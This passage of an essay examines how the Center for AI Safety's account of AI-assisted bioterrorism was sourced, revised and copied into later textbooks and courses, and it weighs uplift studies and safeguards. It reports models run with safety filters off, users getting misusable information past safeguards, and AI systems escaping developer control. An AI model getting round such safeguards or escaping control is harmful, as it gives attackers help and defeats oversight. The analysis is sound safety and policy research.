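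Jonas Sandbrink was more cautious in the same month. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), he called it an open question whether the chatbots of the time taught dangerous knowledge any better than search engines did. But he gave a good example of how they might. One explanation for the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot could have corrected him. His failure also suggests that the number of people with relevant doctorates is a poor guide to how many could build a biological weapon.

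### Do attackers have the advantage?

The overview relies on Esvelt again for this claim. Omicron, a variant of COVID-19, infected a quarter of Americans and half of all Europeans within 100 days of its detection. That is good evidence that a contagious virus can spread faster than companies can make and distribute a vaccine, but it doesn't show that attackers have a permanent advantage. Esvelt wrote his paper largely to explain how defenders could overcome that advantage.

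He proposed better protective equipment for essential workers, lighting that kills germs in indoor air and on surfaces, and routine genetic monitoring to detect anything spreading exponentially. He believed these technologies were within reach and would cost a tiny fraction of existing defense budgets. He estimated that secure, universal screening of DNA orders could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. That measure alone could cancel out a hundredfold increase caused by AI, by the overview's reasoning about proportion.

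Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity later in the section, so they don't think defense is hopeless. But in the subsection they write that "in bioterrorism, the attacker has the advantage", without mentioning that their main source said this could change.

### Criticism and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the quality of the evidence rather than whether a biological attack is possible. In a 2023 LessWrong post called *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined the biological citations in a policy paper that favored restrictions on openly released AI models. 1a3orn complained that the paper's many references made the evidence look solid when much of it led back to a single exercise without a control group.

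The overview's subsection has a similar weakness, because it relies largely on the opinion of one person, Esvelt. Its citations for the destructive power of engineered pandemics, the 30,000 capable people and the speed of omicron all lead to a single paper of his. Its citation for chatbots leads to the MIT exercise, which he conceived and whose write-up he drafted. A reader who sees two reference numbers may assume that two independent groups reached similar conclusions. Esvelt's opinion does deserve attention, since he is a serious biologist who helped invent a technology for spreading genetic changes through wild species.

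The philosopher David Thorstad doesn't think the published arguments justify the high probabilities that people in effective altruism give for an existential biological catastrophe, such as Toby Ord's 1 in 30. This criticism applies to the overview's statement that engineered pandemics "could constitute an existential threat to humanity", but much less to the claim that one could kill millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues give no probability for either.

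*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the existing studies and concluded that there was only weak evidence that AI models made biological attacks more likely. That conclusion was reasonable given the research available in 2023 and 2024. Most public studies with human participants had tested whether AI helped people find information or write plans, and the few in real laboratories were short or had ten participants or fewer.

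The main reply to these critics is about the stakes. Esvelt agrees that a collapse of society isn't "even especially likely", but argues that the world can't tolerate even a tiny chance of one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if people wait for more advanced AI systems before acting, it may be too late. This is a good argument for preparing before the evidence is conclusive. But it is just as strong if the authors admit how weak the evidence is, so it doesn't justify wording in the overview that is stronger than its sources.

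The evidence is also hard to publish, because a convincing public demonstration might help an attacker. Soice and colleagues published only after judging that none of the pathogens their students had found was likely to cause a pandemic. Critics can fairly complain that they can't inspect the evidence, even though researchers have good reason to keep some of it private.

### What have tests found since 2025?

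The best-known result is from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question has several statements, and the person or AI model must pick all the correct ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2025 result, in which the leading model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

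This is much stronger evidence than anything Hendrycks and colleagues could cite in 2023. It means that AI models have the kind of specialist knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. But the test measures what a model knows when an expert has written the question. A beginner might not know what to ask, or might not recognize a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions from eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some participants could use several leading AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

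The study was fairly small. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with AI or without it. A few participants found some of the questions online. AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the improvement may partly reflect people passing on a model's answers, sometimes after making them worse. That could still be dangerous if an attacker lacks answers, but nobody in the study had to do laboratory work.

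*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a laboratory stand-in for the virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off.

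The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for a large effect, which specialists and skilled forecasters had also predicted.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

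With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages of the procedures that the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

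That is far short of the increase by orders of magnitude that the overview predicts. But this trial could not have detected a hundredfold effect, because 6.6 percent of people succeeded without AI, so the rate could rise at most about fifteenfold. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need a task that almost no novice can do unaided and enough participants to observe the rare successes. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. AI might help with those steps, or they might stop most novices even with AI.

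The trial casts doubt on the idea that good written instructions are nearly enough. People in both groups could read the scientific literature, and they had expensive equipment, months of paid time and no reason to hide. More than nine in ten still failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The AI group found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

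The two studies' results probably differ partly because different kinds of people were using the AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In their data, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped, but they couldn't test the idea well because they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. If the idea is true, AI may do more to help people who are already partly trained than to turn beginners into experts. In the earlier formula, s would then rise more than N, but the overview's forecast is only about N.

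Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Machines may also take over some of the manual work that the novices failed at. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. It also reports a laboratory test in which a robot successfully carried out a routine DNA procedure using instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A routine procedure is very different from making a weapon, but the test does mean that a result like Hong and colleagues' can't be taken as a lasting limit, since their participants had to do everything by hand.

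### Why did developers add safeguards?

AI companies adopted stricter protections without waiting for large trials. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so partly because the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire bioweapons in the company's own trials. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic called the protections a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI made a similar decision for ChatGPT agent two months later, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

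These decisions suggest that the companies took the danger seriously and could no longer show that it was absent. They are weaker evidence that the warnings of 2023 were correct, although they are sometimes presented as proof. They also don't show how well safeguards worked. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that someone could misuse.

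By late 2026, developers were also asking whether a new model would add to the danger from AI that people could already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some used Reflection's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, a rival AI model, and researchers graded the plans on 14 points. Comparing Beam with another model instead of a search engine is sensible for a company about to release a model, but both models could give novices a lot of help even if the difference between them is small. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

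## What did the Center for AI Safety keep and change in its later publications?

CAIS puts biology first under malicious use in all its retellings of the overview. The accompanying evidence and remedies vary between versions, and these differences can help show which version a later author had read.

### The newsletter and the website summary

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced the overview in its newsletter in June 2023. The issue covers malicious use in three short paragraphs that follow the order of the paper's subsections: ChatGPT's instructions for making a pathogen, ChaosGPT, propaganda, and authorities that use AI to promote their own version of the truth. It includes none of the paper's figures about biology. CAIS acknowledges in the newsletter, but not in the paper's bioterrorism subsection, that these threats "have not caused any harm so far".

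In the newsletter's list of eight remedies, technical research on AI safety comes first, and defenses against bioweapons and cyberattacks come seventh. CAIS also recommends another new taxonomy of AI risks in the same issue, so it wasn't presenting its own as the only sensible one.

Later that summer, CAIS put a condensed version of the paper on its website. It cross-posted this summary to an online forum, where it said it hoped to make its research more accessible and share its policy recommendations in a more convenient form.

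The condensed version omits the section's most vivid material: the Tokyo attack, the fictional story, the Black Death's 200 million victims, the 30,000 people able to make pathogens, and the rapid spread of omicron. CAIS kept the example of the infected sheep that people supposedly drove across a border in 1320 BCE to spread disease, the 40,000 molecules, and the claim that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months.

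These were odd choices if the aim was to keep the best evidence. The molecules were chemicals, not pathogens, and the halving time was out of date. Esvelt's estimate of 30,000 people was rough, but it was the subsection's only figure for how many people could already make a pathogen. Without it, readers of the summary learn only that the number "is set to increase".

Shortening the text removed some of its faults. In the paper, an AI system generates the molecules "entirely on its own", whereas in the summary, researchers repurpose a system to generate them. The forecast that risk will rise by orders of magnitude has become a vaguer statement about "multiplying the risks". CAIS dropped the claim that attackers have the advantage. It also no longer suggests that terrorists and individuals may be a greater danger than states, only that they are a growing one.

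Other claims became stronger. The paper says that benchtop DNA machines "could avoid" existing screening, while the summary says they "can help rogue actors" get around it. The paper also says developers should have to show that an AI system poses minimal risk of *catastrophic* harm before they release it openly. In the summary, the Center for AI Safety wants them to prove "minimal risk of harm", which is much harder because almost any useful program can do some harm.

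The paper has a sentence in an illustration's caption warning that an AI assistant could give non-experts the directions and designs for biological and chemical weapons. The forum version moves that sentence into the main argument. An author who uses it in body text therefore probably copied it from the forum version or from something based on it.

### The October revision and the textbook

In the June 2023 text, Hendrycks and colleagues say that future versions of the technology "could be even more helpful to potential bioterrorists", without explaining why. By the October revision, they had added that future systems may be able to work out techniques and knowledge that aren't explicitly available anywhere on the internet. This improves the argument because it answers the objection that a terrorist could find the same information with a search engine, but it is still a prediction, and they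 cite nothing to support it.

CAIS put the textbook online in 2024, and the print edition is dated 2025. In the first chapter, Hendrycks reprints the October version of the bioterrorism subsection almost word for word, including the 30,000 people, the 15 months and the molecules that an AI system designed on its own. The section on malicious use still opens with the Tokyo attack and the mistaken claim that it left 5,800 people "seriously injured", so someone who repeats that claim could have found it in either the paper or the textbook.

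The reference numbers are a better way to tell the June paper from the textbook. Throughout the section on malicious use, they are two higher in the textbook. Esvelt's paper, the source for the 30,000 people, is number 6 in the June paper and number 8 in the textbook, and the study of the 40,000 molecules is number 11 in the June paper and number 13 in the textbook. If copied sentences still include these numbers, the numbers are good evidence of which text was copied.

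The textbook chapter's language is softer in at least one place. In June 2023, the overview described opposition to any restrictions on AI as "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology executives, while the textbook describes it as "common". The bioterrorism subsection was not softened in the same way, although several of its sentences go further than their sources.

The largest change is that Hendrycks kept the story about the extremist group but left out the policy suggestions that followed it in the paper, along with the "Positive Vision", a short description of a world that has the danger under control. Hendrycks also kept the introduction's statement that the section will conclude with strategies for reducing the risk, but the section now ends with the story, in which a virus kills millions of people.

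The textbook chapter's account of bioterrorism is more one-sided than the paper's. The paper states that "the attacker has the advantage", but a few pages later it proposes wastewater monitoring, ultraviolet light and better protective equipment. The textbook chapter includes none of these proposals. Its conclusion mentions targeted surveillance and limits on access to the most dangerous AI systems, but not biosecurity. Hendrycks refers readers to a later chapter on governance for ways to reduce malicious use. That chapter has a section called "Improving Resilience", but no heading in the book's table of contents mentions biosecurity.

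| Material on bioterrorism | June 2023 paper | Website summary | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| 30,000 people able to make pathogens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost of gene synthesis halving every 15 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40,000 molecules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers' advantage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge not available on the internet | No | No | Yes |
| Fictional story | Yes | No | Yes |
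| Biosecurity proposals | Yes | Shortened | No |

### What the textbook leaves to others

Hendrycks says in the introduction that the book omits many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage, because other authors already cover them well. The book concentrates on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats that societies aren't prepared for. This division of labor is reasonable, and it partly explains why an engineered pandemic gets more space than fraud, for example. But the book doesn't follow it strictly, since the first chapter has a subsection on persuasive AI that is largely about disinformation.

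He also describes the first chapter as "brief and informal" and says it isn't meant to cover every risk. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's post announcing the textbook and an online course, likewise calls the chapter an informal overview. The chapter is intended to give readers some concrete scenarios before the more rigorous chapters.

Readers may miss some of these warnings. Hendrycks describes the book as "somewhat modular", so people can choose which chapters to read. Students assigned only the first chapter will see the word "informal" and a reference back to the introduction, but not the list of omitted harms. The chapter also looks more authoritative in a textbook from an academic publisher than it did in a paper for a wide audience.

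The material added for students also puts biology first. On the textbook's website, Hendrycks recommends four further readings for the chapter, beginning with a 2023 report by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose on AI and biological weapons. The other three are about AI agents, autonomous weapons and deception by AI systems.

The first of three review questions on the website's *Malicious Use* page asks for two ways advanced AI could help people create bioweapons. The model answer is that AI could generate "novel toxic molecules or proteins" and that chatbots may give terrorists instructions for evading safety protocols and making pathogens. A toxic molecule is not a pathogen, so a student who learns the first part of this answer also learns the paper's leap from chemistry to biology.

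The remaining questions are about people who want AI to replace humanity and about disinformation. No question covers the concentration of power, although the page's description of malicious use mentions "entrenching a totalitarian state". Anyone who studies only the questions will therefore miss the last subsection, on misuse by governments and corporations.

### The WMDP benchmark

In March 2024, researchers at CAIS and many other institutions released a test of whether AI models know things that could help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Hendrycks was one of the project's two senior advisers, and Esvelt was a coauthor.

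The questions are a proxy because publishing dangerous facts would help attackers. They cover knowledge that comes just before the dangerous kind, resembles it or forms one component of it. Experts from at least two organizations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material.

The benchmark also tests a remedy called unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its behavior on harmless text close to the original. If this works, the model does worse on the WMDP questions but about as well as before on ordinary tests. Someone who tricks it into answering a dangerous question then learns little, because the knowledge has been removed.

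This research follows directly from the 2023 overview, in which Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that developers "excise biological capabilities" from general-purpose systems. The benchmark extends this idea to hacking and chemistry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing knowledge suits some subjects better than others, since removing cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest that companies could give approved professionals, such as virologists and security researchers, access to the original model.

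They list biosecurity first among the three subjects, and the detailed sections keep that order. But the first example in their introduction is an AI coding assistant that helps novices carry out cyberattacks, possibly on power grids. Biological weapons come next, introduced with "likewise". The order is therefore looser than in the overview, and hacking has moved from the category of a race between states to malicious use.

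The meaning of malicious use narrowed at the same time. The benchmark is described in its subtitle as a way to measure and reduce malicious use, but it has no questions about propaganda, surveillance or the concentration of power. Those would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions about hazardous facts, because a government doesn't need secret knowledge to spy on its citizens. Even so, the benchmark gives researchers a score to improve for weapons and hacking, but none for the other half of what CAIS had called malicious use.

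Li and colleagues are more careful than the overview about what a model's knowledge implies. They argue that a model with a low score probably can't help much with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### Superintelligence Strategy

By March 2025, Hendrycks was writing for people who work on national security. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and the other senior adviser on the WMDP benchmark. The paper (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats to sabotage each other's AI projects will deter countries from using AI to seize control of the world.

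*Superintelligence Strategy* sorts threats by source, starting with competition between states, then terrorism, then AI systems that escape human control. Under terrorism, it covers bioterrorism first, then cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Bioterrorism is the only one of the overview's four subsections on malicious use that is still in the equivalent place. Deliberately released AI agents now come under loss of control. Censorship and inaccurate information come near the end, in a discussion of political stability, and the fear of a permanent totalitarian regime comes under competition between states. Cyberattacks, which have a long record of real incidents, have moved from the race between states to terrorism. Bioterrorism still comes before them there, but the abstract puts hackers first, in the phrase "hackers and virologists".

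Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang replaced most of the old evidence. Their bioterrorism subsection omits the figures of 30,000 people and 40,000 molecules, the halving cost, and the claim that risk rises in proportion to the number of capable people. They say the Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, instead of giving the earlier figure of 200 million victims.

The new account keeps the Tokyo attack but moves it from the opening of the malicious use section to the bioterrorism subsection. It fixes most of the old account's faults. It names the nerve agent, calls it a chemical weapon, gives the number of injured as "over 5,000" without describing them all as serious cases, and doesn't mention ending the world. But it describes the cult as having "limited expertise", which is at best incomplete, since the cult's lead scientist on biological weapons had a doctorate in virology. It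 also leaves out the cult's failed biological attacks, which would have supported the argument better than the subway attack does.

The main new evidence is that some AI systems without safeguards already do better than experts on virology tests. This is a more direct reason to worry than anything in the overview. The authors also discuss mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that immune systems might fail to recognize. They concede that these would be very hard to create. Because they offer no evidence that AI has brought a terrorist any closer to doing so, mirror bacteria are a reason to fear advanced biology in general.

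The overview gave the attackers' advantage a few sentences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give it its own subsection, with a rule for deciding when to let a technology spread. They say everyone should have a technology that mainly helps defenders, but access should be limited if it mainly helps attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They apply this rule to software with some care, saying that a browser such as Chrome can be fairly resilient because it gets frequent updates, while the systems that run power grids and water plants may go unrepaired for years. They are less careful about biology, where they argue that cures take a long time to develop and that many viruses have none, but don't mention the protective equipment and early detection that CAIS had recommended in 2023.

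Their main remedies also differ. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, they want governments to track AI chips and protect advanced models from theft, and companies to build in safeguards against misuse. Biosecurity was the first remedy in the overview's executive summary. The executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions DNA order screening only as an analogy for the safeguards that AI companies should adopt.

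### Biology in 2025 and 2026

CAIS continued to write about biology. Three issues after its newsletter on *Superintelligence Strategy*, it published one called *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, about the Virology Capabilities Test that it had developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes how approvals, specialized training and medical checks have kept the number of people who can work with dangerous pathogens low. The article warns that AI could now turn "amateurs into capable threat actors", though the Virology Capabilities Test didn't involve amateurs.

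The headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) were very different in 2026. None of the 19 headlines from issue 68 to issue 86, which came out on November 24, mentions biology. Four mention cyberattacks or cybersecurity, including one about attacks on critical infrastructure and another about fears of a "Hackpocalypse". The rest are mostly about politics, new models and AI systems that escaped their developers' control. One of the year's earlier issues covered both cyberattacks and a bill to halt data center construction.

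This is weak evidence that anyone at CAIS now considers bioterrorism less dangerous, because the newsletter covers current events, and in 2026 AI agents carried out real cyberattacks. An issue can also discuss pathogens without mentioning them in its headline. The textbook and the website summary still put biology first, so people who come to CAIS for an introduction to malicious use start with bioterrorism. Newsletter subscribers are more likely to read about hacking.

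## How did courses and teaching texts pass it on?

The CAIS account of bioterrorism reached students within about a month. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, reprinted most of it, with credit to CAIS, for a class that began in July 2023. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a separate organization, later published a textbook chapter with the same figures and a nearly identical sentence, without crediting CAIS.

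### BlueDot's 2023 reading

In June 2023, BlueDot Impact (2023) advertised a 12-week course on AI governance and promised to update the curriculum before it started in mid-July. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a list of that cohort's readings, lists BlueDot's own *Overview of how AI might exacerbate long-running catastrophic risks* first in the second week. The unit's web page, BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI*, also lists it first. The write-up of the MIT classroom exercise, one of CAIS's main sources, is among the optional readings.

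BlueDot Impact acknowledges in the reading that it draws heavily on the CAIS overview and a 2020 article by Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance. Bioterrorism comes first, and most of that section is a long excerpt from the CAIS subsection. The excerpt includes the 30,000 people who can make pathogens, the 15-month halving time, the 40,000 molecules, the instructions from ChatGPT, the attackers' advantage, and the claim that the risk rises in proportion to the number of capable people. BlueDot doesn't question any of this, so it passed on the weaknesses in the evidence to students along with the argument.

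BlueDot marked its cuts with ellipses. It left out the infected sheep of 1320 BCE and a prediction that the means to surpass Cold War bioweapons would spread rapidly. It also cut the sentence in which CAIS moved from a program that designs toxic chemicals to the idea that similar methods could produce bioweapons. That was one of the weakest steps in the subsection, but BlueDot may have cut it only to save space. The chemical experiment still appears under the heading "Bioterrorism". The list of possible attackers still includes Aum Shinrikyo, but students don't learn what the cult did because the excerpt doesn't include the Tokyo anecdote. BlueDot also left out CAIS's biosecurity proposals.

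After the excerpt, BlueDot quotes the Oxford biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, who makes a distinction that CAIS had not made. Language models such as GPT-4 mainly help people who lack knowledge, so they could increase the number of attackers. Biological design tools, which are specialized AI programs, mainly help people who are already skilled, so they could make the worst possible attack worse. The distinction matters for policy because filtering a chatbot's answers does not stop an expert from using a design tool in a laboratory.

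People still distinguish between language models and design tools. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarizes a discussion in which several participants emphasized language models and others focused on design tools. It concludes that the combination makes biological risk harder to govern with a single approach.

But BlueDot chose one of Sandbrink's more alarming passages instead of the one where he was unsure whether chatbots helped more than search engines. Students would have needed that caution more than the distinction, since the section included nothing else about how much a chatbot adds.

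BlueDot's reading follows much of CAIS's order, though it does not use the four CAIS categories. It covers dangers that existed before AI, and other parts of the course deal with AI systems that escape human control. The reading's first three sections cover bioterrorism, disinformation and concentrated power, and contain all of its quotations from the CAIS overview. CAIS's section on malicious use has these subjects in the same order, with deliberately released AI agents after bioterrorism.

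BlueDot evidently took this order from the overview's section on malicious use. It could instead have followed the overview's discussion of existing problems, which covers exactly BlueDot's subject but starts with unequal power.

BlueDot also has no section on hacking. It mentions cyberattacks only as a way for one state to disable another's nuclear forces. This may follow CAIS, which had put cyberattacks under the race between states, but Dafoe's work on conflict could explain it equally well. Students who relied on this reading would have learned about bioterrorism but not about criminal hacking.

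The rest of the course was less consistent about putting bioterrorism first. The course description, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, lists AI-assisted bioterrorism as the second of three examples of catastrophic risk, after powerful AI systems in conflict with human interests.

### Which version did BlueDot copy?

BlueDot kept CAIS's reference numbers, although the reading has no numbered bibliography. The bioterrorism excerpt can't have come from the textbook, where the numbers are two higher. Its numbers are the same in the June 2023 paper and the October revision, but the numbers in BlueDot's other quotations differ between those versions and so can show which one BlueDot quoted.

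| Claim in the overview | Number in BlueDot's reading | Number in early version | Number in October revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of thousands of people pay for chatbots as lovers and friends | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| Interactions with a chatbot contributed to a man's suicide | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| People may retreat to a few authoritative sources | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| AI systems have learned racist and sexist views | 24 | 24 | 26 |
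| People today may be causing moral catastrophes unknowingly | 25 | 25 | 27 |

By October, Hendrycks and colleagues had added two references earlier in the section, one for a remark by the AI scientist Richard Sutton and one about sensationalist newspapers in the 1890s. This raised all the later reference numbers by two. BlueDot therefore copied an earlier version, which fits the date of the course.

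BlueDot probably didn't use the first version of the paper. Its excerpt includes a remark, missing from the original June text, that future AI systems may work out knowledge that isn't available anywhere on the internet. CAIS must have added that remark before it added the two references. The remark also appears with the lower reference numbers in an online forum series that began on June 22, 2023, with Dan H's *Catastrophic Risks from AI #1* (2023). BlueDot could have used the forum text or a revised copy of the paper.

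### How many people read it?

BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, according to its *About us* page, but these totals don't separate the governance course from its other courses. In 2023 it also taught AI alignment and ran a pilot course on pandemics for 100 people, according to *Who we are*. So the classes that discussed this reading that year probably had hundreds of students.

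These counts are rough. BlueDot reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022. Adding the 900 from 2023 gives 1,300, but *Who we are* claims more than 2,000 graduates since 2022, even though the page still describes 2024 as the year ahead. BlueDot may have updated only one of these numbers, or counted different things.

The reading could also have reached many people who never enrolled. Anyone could work through the curriculum online, and BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world used its curricula for their own courses. TYPE III AUDIO made a recording of the reading. But most of the more than 10,000 people BlueDot had trained by 2026 came after it had written a replacement.

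### What changed in 2024

Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact wrote the replacement, *What risks does AI pose?*, which moved bioterrorism down the list of AI risks but kept it first among catastrophic ones. The written version starts with harms that AI already causes, including accidents, discrimination, invasions of privacy and the mistreatment of workers who label data. Bioterrorism comes eighth, just after disinformation, but it is first in the introduction's list of future catastrophes. In the audio edition, it comes seventh, at the head of a group of "anticipated risks".

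He also kept a CAIS excerpt, which he describes as "lightly edited", but he removed the whole paragraph containing the figures of 30,000 people and 15 months and the claim about proportion. He also cut Sandbrink's distinction and the statement that the drug-discovery program had worked "entirely on its own". He dropped the statement that attackers have the advantage but kept the omicron figures that CAIS had used to support it.

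Most of these cuts improved the text, because the evidence for the deleted claims was weak. But unlike BlueDot in 2023, Jones didn't mark the cuts with ellipses, so students might think CAIS wrote the milder version.

Jones then added a study by RAND, a research organization, which found that chatbots with safety training did not substantially increase the risk beyond what was already on the internet. The 2023 reading had included no comparison with the internet. But Jones also added a finding by researchers at MIT and elsewhere that a model without safety training let people collect, in under an hour, the key information about making a historical pandemic virus. Jones notes that someone could remove the safety training from an openly available model for $200.

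BlueDot also began to assign CAIS's summary, by Hendrycks and colleagues. BlueDot Impact (2024) dates the recording of Jones's text to April 23, 2024, and its recording of the summary to April 29. The summary keeps the four categories and the bioterrorism-first order. It also includes the outdated 15-month halving time, so students who had just read Jones's shortened excerpt could still pick up that figure in the same course.

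The episode list for BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* also includes an excerpt from the CAIS textbook, but it comes from the part on rogue AIs rather than malicious use. For biology, BlueDot assigned pages from a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, as an example of how societies can become more resilient. These pages gave students an account of how people might defend themselves, which the textbook's opening chapter lacks.

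BlueDot's newer courses depend less on CAIS. One unit, *Pathways to Harm*, doesn't list the overview, and its only reading with bioterrorism in the title is an article on how real the risk is. *Preventing Engineered Pandemics*, from BlueDot's biosecurity course, lists Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more direct source on what AI models can do. BlueDot also has its own text, Saunter's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics*, with separate parts on language models and biological tools. But *The Risks of AI*, a unit in another BlueDot course, still assigns Jones's text, and with it the shortened CAIS excerpt.

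### The AI Safety Atlas

The *AI Safety Atlas* is an online textbook from CeSIA. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* covers biology before cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and attacks on AI systems themselves. It cites research from 2024, so it came out well after the overview. CeSIA introduces biology as "one of the most concerning cases", but doesn't quite claim that it is the worst. It later writes that the pattern it described in biology and hacking appears "even more dramatically" in military systems, so the order evidently isn't a strict ranking.

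The best evidence of borrowing comes before the part on biology. Hendrycks and colleagues had described "the growing potential for AIs to empower malicious actors" as one of the gravest dangers of the near future. CeSIA's sentence has "So" where theirs has "Thus" and "may be" where theirs has "is", but the other 22 words are the same and in the same order.

The preceding sentence in the Atlas also resembles one in the overview. In both, a single person is enough to cause "significant devastation" when many people have access to a powerful technology. Two authors could easily have that thought independently, but in the Atlas it comes right before a sentence that is almost certainly a copy. CeSIA must have taken the wording from CAIS or from another text that had copied CAIS. The page doesn't cite the overview.

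The figures are weaker evidence that CeSIA drew on CAIS. CeSIA gives the 40,000 molecules, the 30,000 people and the 15-month halving time, and credits them to Fabio Urbina and colleagues, Kevin Esvelt and Robert Carlson. CAIS uses the same sources, but anybody could have read them. The halving time is the strongest sign of borrowing among the three. It was out of date, so a writer looking for the current trend probably wouldn't have chosen it unless they had found it in CAIS's work.

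CeSIA's Atlas describes the 30,000 as people who could follow basic instructions for assembling a virus, as Esvelt meant, not people who could create new ones. If CeSIA did start with CAIS, then someone at CeSIA checked at least one source. The Atlas does attribute Esvelt's estimate to "experts", though.

CeSIA states CAIS's prediction about the molecules as fact. CAIS wrote that some of them "may be deadlier" than any known chemical weapon, while CeSIA writes that some "were more deadly".

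CeSIA's most useful addition is an explanation of why biological weapons are hard to make. CeSIA says they require laboratory skills, unwritten practical knowledge, access to restricted materials and equipment, and complicated testing. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote mainly about how quickly such obstacles were shrinking. CeSIA also covers that, citing cheaper DNA and laboratories that take instructions over the internet, but it explains the obstacles first.

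The Atlas also cites the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in 2024 that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons beyond existing sources of information. CeSIA puts this finding right after the MIT classroom exercise, so readers can see that an alarming demonstration doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. CeSIA then warns that this could change with better models, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

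### The 2025 version of the chapter

Grey and Segerie (2025) revised the Atlas chapter and published it that September as a paper, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which they say is meant to be chapter 2 of the textbook. They kept the sentence about malicious actors and the three figures, but they don't credit CAIS for the sentence or anywhere in their section on biology.

They probably still knew some of CAIS's research. Both versions of the chapter credit two diagrams, one of the steps toward a bioweapon and one of the stages of a cyberattack, to "Li et al., 2024". This is evidently the paper on the WMDP benchmark, which CAIS helped create.

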